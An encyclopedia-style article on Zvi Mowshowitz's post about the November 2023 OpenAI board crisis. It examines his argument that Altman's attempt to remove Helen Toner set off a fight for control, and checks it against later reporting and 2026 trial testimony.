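# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: The Battle of the Board"

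## OpenAI's board, the five days of November 2023 and how the post was written

*OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* is a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on artificial intelligence. It appeared on 22 November 2023, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase and on the forum LessWrong. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, five days earlier, and the two sides had agreed on his return hours before the post appeared. Mowshowitz mainly argues that the crisis was a fight for control of OpenAI, and that Altman started it by trying to push one of the directors, Helen Toner, off the board.

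### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders, including Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to be funded by donations. Metz, Mickle and Isaac recounted in the New York Times on 21 November 2023 that computing turned out to cost far more than donors would give. After Musk left in 2018, the others created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, including $1 billion from Microsoft.

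A group of practising lawyers described the resulting structure in LegalTech News. OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit with the tax status of a public charity, sat at the top. From 2019, a "capped-profit" company beneath it sold the products and took the investments. Contracts limited how much the company's investors and employees could earn, because OpenAI's early backers thought that a pure profit motive would get in the way of its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

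Under OpenAI's charter, the directors' first duty is to humanity, and the company explicitly warned investors that it might never make them any money. Mowshowitz had stressed that warning two days before the post, in his news compilation *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. He takes the charter literally and builds much of his case against Altman by asking whether particular actions fit it.

The lawyers were less sure that the charter could support that. Delaware law holds nonprofit directors to much the same duties as directors of ordinary corporations. They must inform themselves before they decide and put the corporation's interests above their own. In LegalTech News, the lawyers doubted that loyalty to the corporation could include serving "all of humanity" while disregarding the subsidiary's investors and employees.

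OpenAI had by then raised about $13 billion from investors, none of whom had a seat on the board. Its employees were weeks away from selling some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

### The six directors

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining six could not agree on replacements. According to Metz and colleagues, they vetted four candidates for one seat and then deadlocked over which to appoint. The descriptions of the six below come mainly from the lawyers' account and from a New York Times article that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

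| Director | Position at OpenAI | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, co-founder | Was seeking money for a chip company and exploring an AI hardware venture |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board, co-founder | Former chief technology officer of Stripe |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-founder | – |
| Adam D'Angelo | None | Chief executive of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook |
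| Tasha McCauley | None | Technology entrepreneur, adjunct scientist at the RAND Corporation |
| Helen Toner | None | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the outside directors. Toner belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could end in catastrophe.

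OpenAI's board had three insiders and three outsiders, which is unusual for a charity. As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Facts from a Weekend*, a charity's board usually needs a majority of people whom the organisation does not employ. OpenAI instead claimed a majority with no financial stake in the company. Because Altman held no equity, it could count him as independent along with the three outsiders, making four of the six.

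### From the firing to the agreement

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the board told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that it was going to fire Sam Altman. Microsoft got one minute's notice, and as far as Mowshowitz could establish that weekend, nobody else outside the board knew in advance.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever read Altman a statement on a video call to which the directors had not invited Brockman. OpenAI (2023) posted a public version that afternoon. The only reason it gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job, and they gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chairmanship but keep his job, reporting to the new chief executive. He quit the same day, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits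 After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.

Within hours, OpenAI's executives held a video call with the remaining directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that they were endangering the company and so failing in their duty. Toner answered that the board's duty was to the mission, and that destroying the company could be consistent with it. Her answer did the board considerable harm. By Monday, employees had repeated it in their letter of protest, but with "would" in place of "could".

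Altman's side gave the directors two deadlines to resign, at 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday 18 November and Sunday 19 November, and both passed. Newspapers reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign. The talks stalled over who would replace them and whether they would issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. Such a statement might have exposed them legally after what they had said on Friday. On Sunday Altman went into OpenAI's offices and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's pass.

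By then Murati was trying to rehire Altman, while the board was looking for another chief executive. According to Mowshowitz, the board approached Nat Friedman and Alex Wang before hiring Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development and put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5 and 50 percent. But in his first public statement after taking the job, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning and that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

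At 2:53 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. At 8:15 a.m. Sutskever wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Brockman's wife, Anna, had urged Sutskever at the office on Sunday to change course, Metz and colleagues reported, and some hours later he signed the employees' letter. Murati was the first signatory and he was the twelfth.

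The employees complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. They demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. At first 505 of the 770 employees had signed, then about 650. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* put the share above 95 percent by mid-afternoon on Monday, which would be more than 730 people.

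Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive under an initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Mowshowitz gives some of the credit to Shear, who could not get a full explanation from the board either and had threatened to quit unless it gave him one.

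Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. The employees got Altman back as chief executive and one of the two directors they had suggested, but one of the directors who had fired him stayed on, and the new board agreed to oversee an independent review of the events. Mowshowitz therefore insisted the next day that the fight was not over.

### The author

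Before turning to AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and entered its Hall of Fame in 2007. He later worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. He belongs to the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, whose members try to reason well and were worried about AI long before ChatGPT.

Mowshowitz is not neutral on the subject. As he says in the post, he thinks that advanced AI could be fatal to humanity and that making it safe will be very hard, harder than Altman understands. When the board picked Shear, he wrote that he could not think of a clearly better choice for a board that wanted an outsider who took existential risk seriously. The following month he published an essay in Vox headlined "We're still in a fight for survival when it comes to AI safety".

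In a comment under the post, one of the people who run LessWrong mentioned that Mowshowitz sits on the board of the site's fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives donations for a project without charitable status of its own. The sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, lists him as a director on its website. Its tax filing for 2023, available through ProPublica, lists him as an unpaid board member in the same table as the salaries of several LessWrong staff.

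The seat gave him no stake in OpenAI, but it does place him well inside the circle that was taking much of the blame that week. In *Facts from a Weekend* he noted that investors and founders were saying the firing would permanently discredit EA and all concern about AI safety, and he called the episode a disaster whatever else it might be.

### What he had to work with

Mowshowitz published *Facts from a Weekend* on 20 November, while employees were still signing their letter. He promised to compile rather than interpret, and mostly kept to times, statements, the text of the letter and Shear's note. But he also made some judgments, calling the removal "massively botched" and Altman's handling of his employees "very well played". He wrote that, based on what people knew then, the story had no villains, only people doing their best under stress with very different information.

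Two days later Mowshowitz could say who had started the fight. The main new source in between was the New York Times article *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Until then there were two explanations, neither with much detail. The board's own statement suggested that it had fired Altman mainly for misleading the directors. The other explanation, that the board had fired him mainly over the dangers of AI, had support from *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a long article of 20 November by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought that this article strongly favoured a dispute between getting products to market and proceeding cautiously. On 22 November Willison called the New York Times article the first reporting he had seen with even "a glimmer of an explanation".

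Metz and colleagues had an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over a research paper she had co-written, which he thought critical of OpenAI. A person involved in the conversations told them that senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed removing her, and two people familiar with the board's deliberations described how Sutskever changed sides. Metz and colleagues listed the quarrel among several tensions but did not write that it caused the firing. Mowshowitz also read Toner's paper and used other public material: a January interview in which D'Angelo said that OpenAI would never be one of the five biggest technology companies, reports of Altman's fundraising for a chip venture, and an article on lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. He cites no interviews of his own with anyone involved.

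Mowshowitz had little material to work from, so a good deal of the post had to be guesswork. He often labels the guesses, which lets readers discount them. "We do not know what the board knew", he writes, or which combination of factors decided the matter. He places McCauley in the cautious camp but adds "I presume from what we know", and he writes that if Toner had gone, "presumably Altman would have moved to reshape the rest of the board".

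Other claims carry no label. Mowshowitz states in the first section's heading that Altman started the fight, but in the text below it he writes only that a recent move by Altman "likely played a part" in forcing the board to act. He writes that Altman's intermediate goal has been "from the beginning, full personal control of OpenAI", but offers no document or witness for this claim about eight years of Altman's intentions. He also says that Altman had used a similar tactic at Reddit, manufacturing a crisis that made others give up power. A LessWrong reader who had found only praise of Altman from Reddit's chief executive asked for a link.

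The post states one claim more firmly than its source does. Mowshowitz writes that the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI after the board declined to remove Altman. Metz and colleagues reported such an attempt, citing three people, but they also printed a denial that the post omits. Anthropic said there had been "no attempt to 'oust' Sam Altman" when its founders left.

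## The argument that this was a fight for control

Mowshowitz does not number the steps of his argument, but there are five:

1. A charity's board has little power except to choose its own members and to hire or fire the chief executive.
2. Altman could count on two of OpenAI's six board seats, his own and Brockman's, and wanted control of the whole board.
3. In October 2023 he used a paper by Toner as a pretext for pushing her off the board.
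4. With Toner gone, he would have filled the board with people loyal to him.
5. The other directors could stop him only by firing him, and only while Sutskever would vote with them.

A single seat mattered so much because a charity has no shareholders to overrule its directors. Mowshowitz writes that whoever has a majority at one meeting can take over the board permanently.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later described the powers of nonprofit boards in similar terms as a paid expert witness for Musk in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he told the jury that directors oversee a nonprofit but do not manage it, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of their most important duties. But Mowshowitz's claim that the board "only has one move", to fire or not to fire, is too strong, because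 by his own account it can also appoint directors.

### Counting the votes

Altman believed that Sutskever, his co-founder, would never back an attempt to fire him. The table shows how the board would have split if he was right and if he was wrong, with Altman's votes listed first. The top row uses Mowshowitz's later estimate that five of the nine directors at the start of 2023 were loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever.

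| Board | Sutskever with Altman | Sutskever against Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, early 2023 | 6–3 | 5–4 |
| Six directors, November 2023 | 3–3 | 2–4 |
| Five directors, without Toner | 3–2 | 2–3 |
| Seven directors, without Toner and with two new Altman allies | 5–2 | 4–3 |

With the board split 3–3, neither side could fill the empty seats. Without Toner, Altman could have filled them with a 3–2 majority, and after appointing two allies he would no longer have needed Sutskever's vote.

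If Sutskever had already turned against Altman, though, removing Toner would not have protected Altman straight away, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have fired him by 3–2. Toner's seat mattered in case Sutskever returned to Altman's side, which would have led to a tie if she were still on the board and a win for Altman if she were not.

It is less clear how Altman could have removed Toner, since a tied motion normally fails. LessWrong readers who searched OpenAI's bylaws for a rule on ties found none. One guessed that Toner could not have voted on her own removal, which would have made the vote 3–2. Another thought that Altman never meant to hold a vote, because openly voting to expel a colleague would have made the board's conflict public. He only had to convince enough directors that she should go. This second explanation seems likelier, and it fits what reporters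 have since found.

### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

Toner published *Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals* in October 2023 with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. A costly signal is one that would be expensive to send insincerely. A company that holds back a finished product for safety, for example, loses money, so outsiders have some reason to believe that it cares about safety. The paper credited OpenAI with some costly signals and Anthropic with more. It also blamed the launch of ChatGPT for setting off a race between AI companies. Mowshowitz thinks all of this is plainly true. He also calls the paper "a trifle", so obscure that he could not remember having seen it.

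In his email to colleagues, Altman called the paper dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Mowshowitz doubts that Altman believed the criticism carried that much weight, and cannot see how the investigation was relevant. He thinks even Altman's rebuke of Toner went against the charity's mission, and he calls the attempt to remove her from the board "a smoking gun", though he understands why the directors did not expect others to agree.

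Some of Mowshowitz's readers thought Toner was wrong to criticise OpenAI in public. One could not imagine any board tolerating a director who did that. This reader argued that Toner had a seat in one of the few rooms where decisions about AI safety are made, and that in return she should have kept her criticism inside it or resigned first. Others replied that company directors sometimes argue publicly for closing a division, and that legislators who lose a vote voice their disagreement without resigning. They added that if a researcher may not criticise OpenAI, nobody has much reason to believe her when she praises it.

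Many boards probably do expect discretion, so the rebuke alone is weak evidence of a bid for power. What Altman reportedly did next is much stronger evidence. In December 2023 the New York Times reported that he had falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. In 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported that he had told this to Sutskever. Mowshowitz, who went through Hagey's article in *OpenAI #12* (2025), thinks this lie would have been enough to justify firing Altman.

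The lie also fits the vote count, since Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and McCauley would have made up four of the six votes. If Sutskever had believed the lie, he would have thought that Toner had already lost and that he only had to go along, but the directors compared notes.

Altman's side has admitted part of this. A person familiar with his thinking told the New Yorker in December 2023 that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to get a director removed, but denied that he had manipulated the board. At the 2026 trial, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Nobody now seriously disputes that he tried to remove Toner, but whether he lied to do it is still disputed.

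Mowshowitz knew much less in November 2023, when he had little beyond the New York Times article to go on. A commenter complained that the newspaper only hinted that the quarrel had set off the firing, and that the whole post depended on the hint being true. That was a fair criticism of the evidence at the time. The case is stronger without the unsourced comparison with Reddit.

### Who moved first

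"We don't know who started it," another commenter wrote, adding that most of the people involved might not know either. Sutskever's testimony has since strengthened this objection. He said under oath for Musk's lawsuit, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He would not call it planning, because it had not been feasible. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he said much the same at the trial. By his account, he was considering the removal before Toner's paper came out.

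In trial testimony reported by The Verge (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026), Toner also said the firing started with Sutskever, when he contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. She said the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, not on any one thing Altman had done.

The heading "Altman Started it" is hard to defend, because Sutskever wanted Altman gone long before Altman tried to remove Toner from the board. The claim below it that Altman's move "likely played a part" in forcing the board to act still looks right. The move gave directors who already distrusted Altman another reason to distrust him and a reason to act quickly.

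The board had shrunk in between. Sutskever testified that the departures of 2023 made a majority possible. On the nine-member board, he and the outside directors would have lost 5–4, but after Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left, they could win 4–2. In *OpenAI #12* Mowshowitz blames Altman, who knew plenty of qualified people and could have replaced his allies while he still had the votes. Mowshowitz calls his failure to replace any of the three "a truly epic level of incompetence".

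Mowshowitz may be wrong to count Zilis as an ally of Altman. She is the mother of four of Musk's children, and according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) she had kept her relationship with Musk secret from Altman. Without her, Altman had four sure votes instead of five, and Sutskever might have had a chance earlier than he thought.

The lapsed seats also fit poorly with Mowshowitz's 2023 claim that Altman had wanted full personal control "from the beginning". Someone with that aim would be unlikely to lose a board majority through neglect. Altman may have been careless, as Mowshowitz now thinks. One LessWrong commenter suggested instead that Altman was sincere when he helped to create a board that could fire him, and changed his mind only once OpenAI had become a huge success. That explanation accounts for the empty seats without assuming that a famously skilled political operator was incompetent.

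### What else the board could have done

Mowshowitz says the directors had to choose in November 2023 between firing Altman and letting him finish taking over. A commenter who claimed no understanding of corporate politics asked why a 4–2 majority could not do something in between. The commenter suggested appointing more directors, removing Brockman from the board, or removing Altman from the board but keeping him as chief executive. The majority could also have changed how OpenAI chose its directors, the commenter suggested, or publicly backed Toner and asked Altman for a plan to catch up with Anthropic on safety.

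Most of these alternatives would have left Altman free to try again. Appointing new directors is harder to dismiss. Two independent directors would have turned the 4–2 majority against Altman into 6–2, and he would still have lost 5–3 if Sutskever had then changed sides. But the four would have had to agree on names, which the full board had just spent months failing to do.

People who defended the firing replied that Altman would have treated the appointment of new directors as a vote of no confidence and fought back while still chief executive. They also thought the majority was too fragile to wait. One described the board as four groups that had briefly come together: Altman and Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, and the other two outside directors. Within three days Sutskever had changed sides, and D'Angelo apparently helped negotiate Altman's return. But Sutskever changed sides during a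 staff revolt caused by the firing, and nobody knows whether he would have done so in a dispute over two new directors.

Another commenter thought that the four should at least have called a full meeting, told Altman and Brockman what they intended, and listened to the answer. He guessed that they were afraid Altman would change one of their minds, and asked whether people that unsure of a decision should be making it. The reply was that Altman would have secured the support of the staff and Microsoft before the meeting. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, also noted that the directors had given Altman no chance to respond.

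One reader was certain that the board had at least warned Altman earlier. Another asked why, in that case, nobody had told reporters and the board's statement didn't mention it, since a warning he had ignored would have been the easiest reason to give for firing him.

After reading Sutskever's testimony, Mowshowitz still thought the directors would have won if they had explained themselves from the start and otherwise acted competently, and that Murati could have become chief executive. He disagrees with the bleaker view that Altman had controlled OpenAI for years. On that view, formal votes counted for little because most of the staff would follow Altman out and Microsoft would hire them, so the firing was never going to work.

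### Risking OpenAI to keep control of it

Mowshowitz thought that after the board fired Altman, both sides would accept him back as chief executive on the right terms, but each would rather see OpenAI fall apart than give the other control of the board.

Altman had an alternative to fighting, because investors would have funded almost anything he wanted to do next. OpenAI could also have raised money without him. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, a March 2024 post, Mowshowitz pointed out that fired chief executives rarely fight as Altman did, and that Altman himself had not fought when he lost his position at the startup incubator Y Combinator. But Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, so he would not have lost money directly if it had collapsed.

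The employees had a lot to lose. The investment firm Thrive put its planned investment on hold within hours of the firing, and suggested that the deal and the staff's payouts from it would go ahead only if Altman came back. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

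Mowshowitz's evidence from the board's side is Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. He finds the remark reasonable because she was comparing a ruined OpenAI with one that Altman controlled completely and pushed ahead without enough care. For someone with her duties, the second might well be worse.

But a director can believe this without being ready to act on it, and Mowshowitz no longer presents the two sides as equally willing to destroy OpenAI. In March 2024 he wrote that Altman had been counting on the directors to cave in before the company failed. In *OpenAI #12* he wrote that Altman had been willing to burn the company down "and the board wasn't". This later version fits the events better. Sutskever gave way on the Monday, when most of the employees were threatening to leave, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing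 to destabilise OpenAI. If that is right, they were not prepared to risk the company when they fired Altman, and learned only afterwards that he would risk it.

### What became of the new board

Even so, Mowshowitz found the settlement encouraging. It kept D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, on the board, and Mowshowitz thought Summers might also prove independent. He thought the three directors might choose a larger board that had the standing and experience the old directors lacked and could be "a proper check on Altman", though he gave no probability for this.

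In March 2024 the board grew to seven when Altman returned and three new members joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. "It is largely over," Mowshowitz wrote. He knew of no strong ties between the newcomers and Altman, so he did not think Altman would necessarily control them in another crisis. But as far as he could tell, they had no technical understanding of AI and had never expressed a view on its dangers. He wanted at least one technical expert besides Altman and one strong advocate for taking existential risk seriously. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified at the 2026 trial that the replacements' lack of safety experience had worried her too.

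The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Mowshowitz quoted in the same post, was more pessimistic and predicted that loyalists would gradually replace the uncommitted outsiders until Altman's majority could survive one or two defections. By 2025 Mowshowitz considered Altman effectively in control, and thought his assurances that the board could fire him meant very little in practice. He inferred this mainly from later events at OpenAI, such as the loss of most of its leading safety researchers, rather than from any vote Altman had won.

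Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed the same point at the trial. He asked whether the charity's board could really dismiss OpenAI's executives, as the company maintains, and presented texts between Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor from the weekend after the firing, days before Taylor became chairman. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* (2026) describes the exchange. The website The Slop quotes Taylor's testimony that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members". The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that outcome does not show how the directors would vote in a crisis.

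Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance of a second firing. She thought the new directors were pressing OpenAI harder to earn money for investors, which is nearly the opposite of the check Mowshowitz had hoped for.

OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Summers left the board in November 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. That made ten directors, still including Taylor, Altman and D'Angelo, according to 金融界's *OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news item.

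In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the kind of director Mowshowitz had asked for. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, joined its board and the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of humans losing control of AI very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He has a vote on the Foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board.

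## The motives given to each person, checked against later evidence

Several people whose motives Mowshowitz had to guess at have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is a plain-text copy of Sutskever's questioning on 1 October 2025. In May 2026 the jury heard from Sutskever, Altman, Murati, Toner and McCauley, some of them on video. Their testimony is better evidence than what unnamed sources said in 2023, although all five had reputations to defend.

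### Altman

Mowshowitz thought that Altman wanted to run OpenAI for now as an ordinary big technology company in partnership with Microsoft, and in the longer run to have personal control over the building of AGI. He believed that Altman sincerely thought his way was best for everyone. Altman had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and testified frankly to Congress. To explain why such a person would seek power, Mowshowitz borrowed the idea of "instrumental convergence" from AI safety, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

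Testimony can hardly confirm or refute that. The most relevant part is Altman's account of 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman told the jury OpenAI's founders did not want any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He doubted that Musk would ever give control back, because he had seen that leaders of successful startups rarely do, ABC7 News reported. Altman's reasoning is also a good argument for a board that can dismiss him. His attempt to push Toner out fits badly with that reasoning, but he may believe it and still make an exception for himself, as people often do.

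Mowshowitz's claim that Altman had "zero equity" in OpenAI was not quite right. According to Bloomberg, Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator. This interest alone is weak evidence that he was motivated by money.

Sutskever now seems resigned to someone like Altman being in charge of AGI. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge would most likely be very good with power, and that choosing that person would be like "choosing between different politicians". Mowshowitz now holds a similar view. In his commentary on the deposition, he writes that Altman has a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even compared with his peers, but that he would not swap Altman for a generic replacement. He also quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who expects history to show that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone".

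### The outside directors

According to the post, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo do not want OpenAI to fuel a race with other laboratories, and they want proper controls, including government ones, in place before anyone builds AGI. A reader would therefore expect that they fired Altman for moving too fast.

Toner and McCauley gave other reasons. Toner testified that the behaviour she objected to "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies and the concerns of senior leaders. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice.

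WilmerHale had reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. It found that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they expected the firing to ease internal management problems, and that their 17 November statement described their reasons accurately.

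The new board commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary of these findings, without the underlying evidence. The board had kept Altman as chief executive and had no reason to flatter the people who fired him, so its support for their explanation is some evidence that the explanation is true. But it did have a reason to play down any worry about safety, because such a worry might have alarmed customers and regulators.

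McCauley connected the two in her testimony. She had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. That structure only worked if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. She testified that she increasingly doubted whether the charity was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Her concern about AI made honesty more important to her, but she lost trust in Altman because of how he behaved.

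Mowshowitz was probably right about what these directors wanted for OpenAI, but that was not their main reason for firing Altman. He now writes that the fight was mostly about "ordinary business issues" and that he said so at the time, which is only partly true. He did write in 2023 that the directors had many small reasons to distrust Altman, but he gave more space to their disagreements with him over speed, caution and the charter.

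Mowshowitz inferred D'Angelo's motive from his remark that OpenAI should not become a big technology company. Sutskever later testified that D'Angelo was probably the director who asked him to prepare a memo on Altman, and recalled D'Angelo asking whether there were screenshots. That question suggests D'Angelo was looking for proof of misconduct.

### Toner's remark about the mission

Mowshowitz complained that people had misrepresented Toner's remark about destroying OpenAI. He took it as comparing that outcome with a company under Altman's complete control. Sutskever said in his deposition that the executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled that Toner replied with "something to the effect of that it is consistent", and thought she had put it even more directly. He could imagine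 extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

His recollection is closer to the employees' letter, which used "would", than to the milder version with "could". In his account, nobody mentions Altman taking over the board; Mowshowitz added that comparison. Toner may well have had it in mind, since Altman had just tried to push her out, but the executives on the call could not have known that from what she said.

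OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to Anthropic. He vaguely remembered that she had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He testified that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He recalled that Toner supported it most and that he was "very unhappy about it". The talks were very brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

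Toner says Sutskever's version of the merger talks is untrue, and Mowshowitz finds her highly credible. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. Even if he remembers the rest correctly, the talks show what Toner was willing to consider once OpenAI was in danger, which is weak evidence of why she voted to fire Altman.

### Sutskever

Mowshowitz wrote that Sutskever loved OpenAI and its people, and had reportedly come to think AGI might be very close. Sutskever was also reportedly worried that Altman was moving too fast, with too little regard for the risks. Mowshowitz thought Sutskever changed sides because the dispute threatened to tear the company apart.

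Sutskever has confirmed the explanation for changing sides, telling the jury that he signed the employees' letter to try to save the company. Musk's lawyer suggested that Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were the reason. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had not been concerned about losing them, and his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth. At the trial he estimated his current stake at about $7 billion. He had also misjudged the staff, whom he had not expected "to feel strongly either way" about the firing.

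Sutskever's reasons for wanting Altman gone were mostly about management. His memo opens with the accusation that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against each other. Sutskever was one of those executives. According to Hagey's 2025 article, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #12*, Altman promised both Sutskever and another leading researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months of productivity as a result, and Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman at that point.

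Safety was one of Sutskever's motives. At the trial, he said he was concerned that Altman's behaviour did not help to maintain a safe environment for developing AI, ABC7 News reported. But he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director, and at one point he supported removing her, so he was not trying to protect her.

### The memo and its sources

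Sutskever's memo is 52 pages long. He sent it only to the outside directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also sent the board a separate memo about Brockman.

The second memo probably explains why another page count has circulated. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of memos, drawing on Slack messages and personnel documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. That total covers the memos on both Altman and Brockman, so the Brockman memo would be about 18 pages long.

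Much of the Altman memo came from Murati. Sutskever testified that she had given him "most or all" of the screenshots. She was also his only source for several of the accusations:

- **Y Combinator:** Sutskever wrote that the startup incubator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap.
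- **Stripe:** He wrote that Brockman had "essentially" been fired from his previous company. He did not ask Brockman.
- **GPT-4 Turbo:** He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought about taking this model to the joint safety board, an OpenAI and Microsoft body that was meant to approve certain releases. He did not ask Kwon, and he did not know whether the model had in fact gone through the review.
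- **Daniela Amodei:** He wrote that Altman had set her and Murati against each other while Amodei still worked at OpenAI.

When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he does not know whether they did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

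The memo drew on Sutskever's own experience of the dispute over Pachocki as well as on Murati. He testified that Altman told him and Pachocki "conflicting things" about how the company would be run. Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei is a second insider with similar complaints, but he now runs OpenAI's main competitor. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had also wanted Brockman fired and wanted to run all of OpenAI's research himself.

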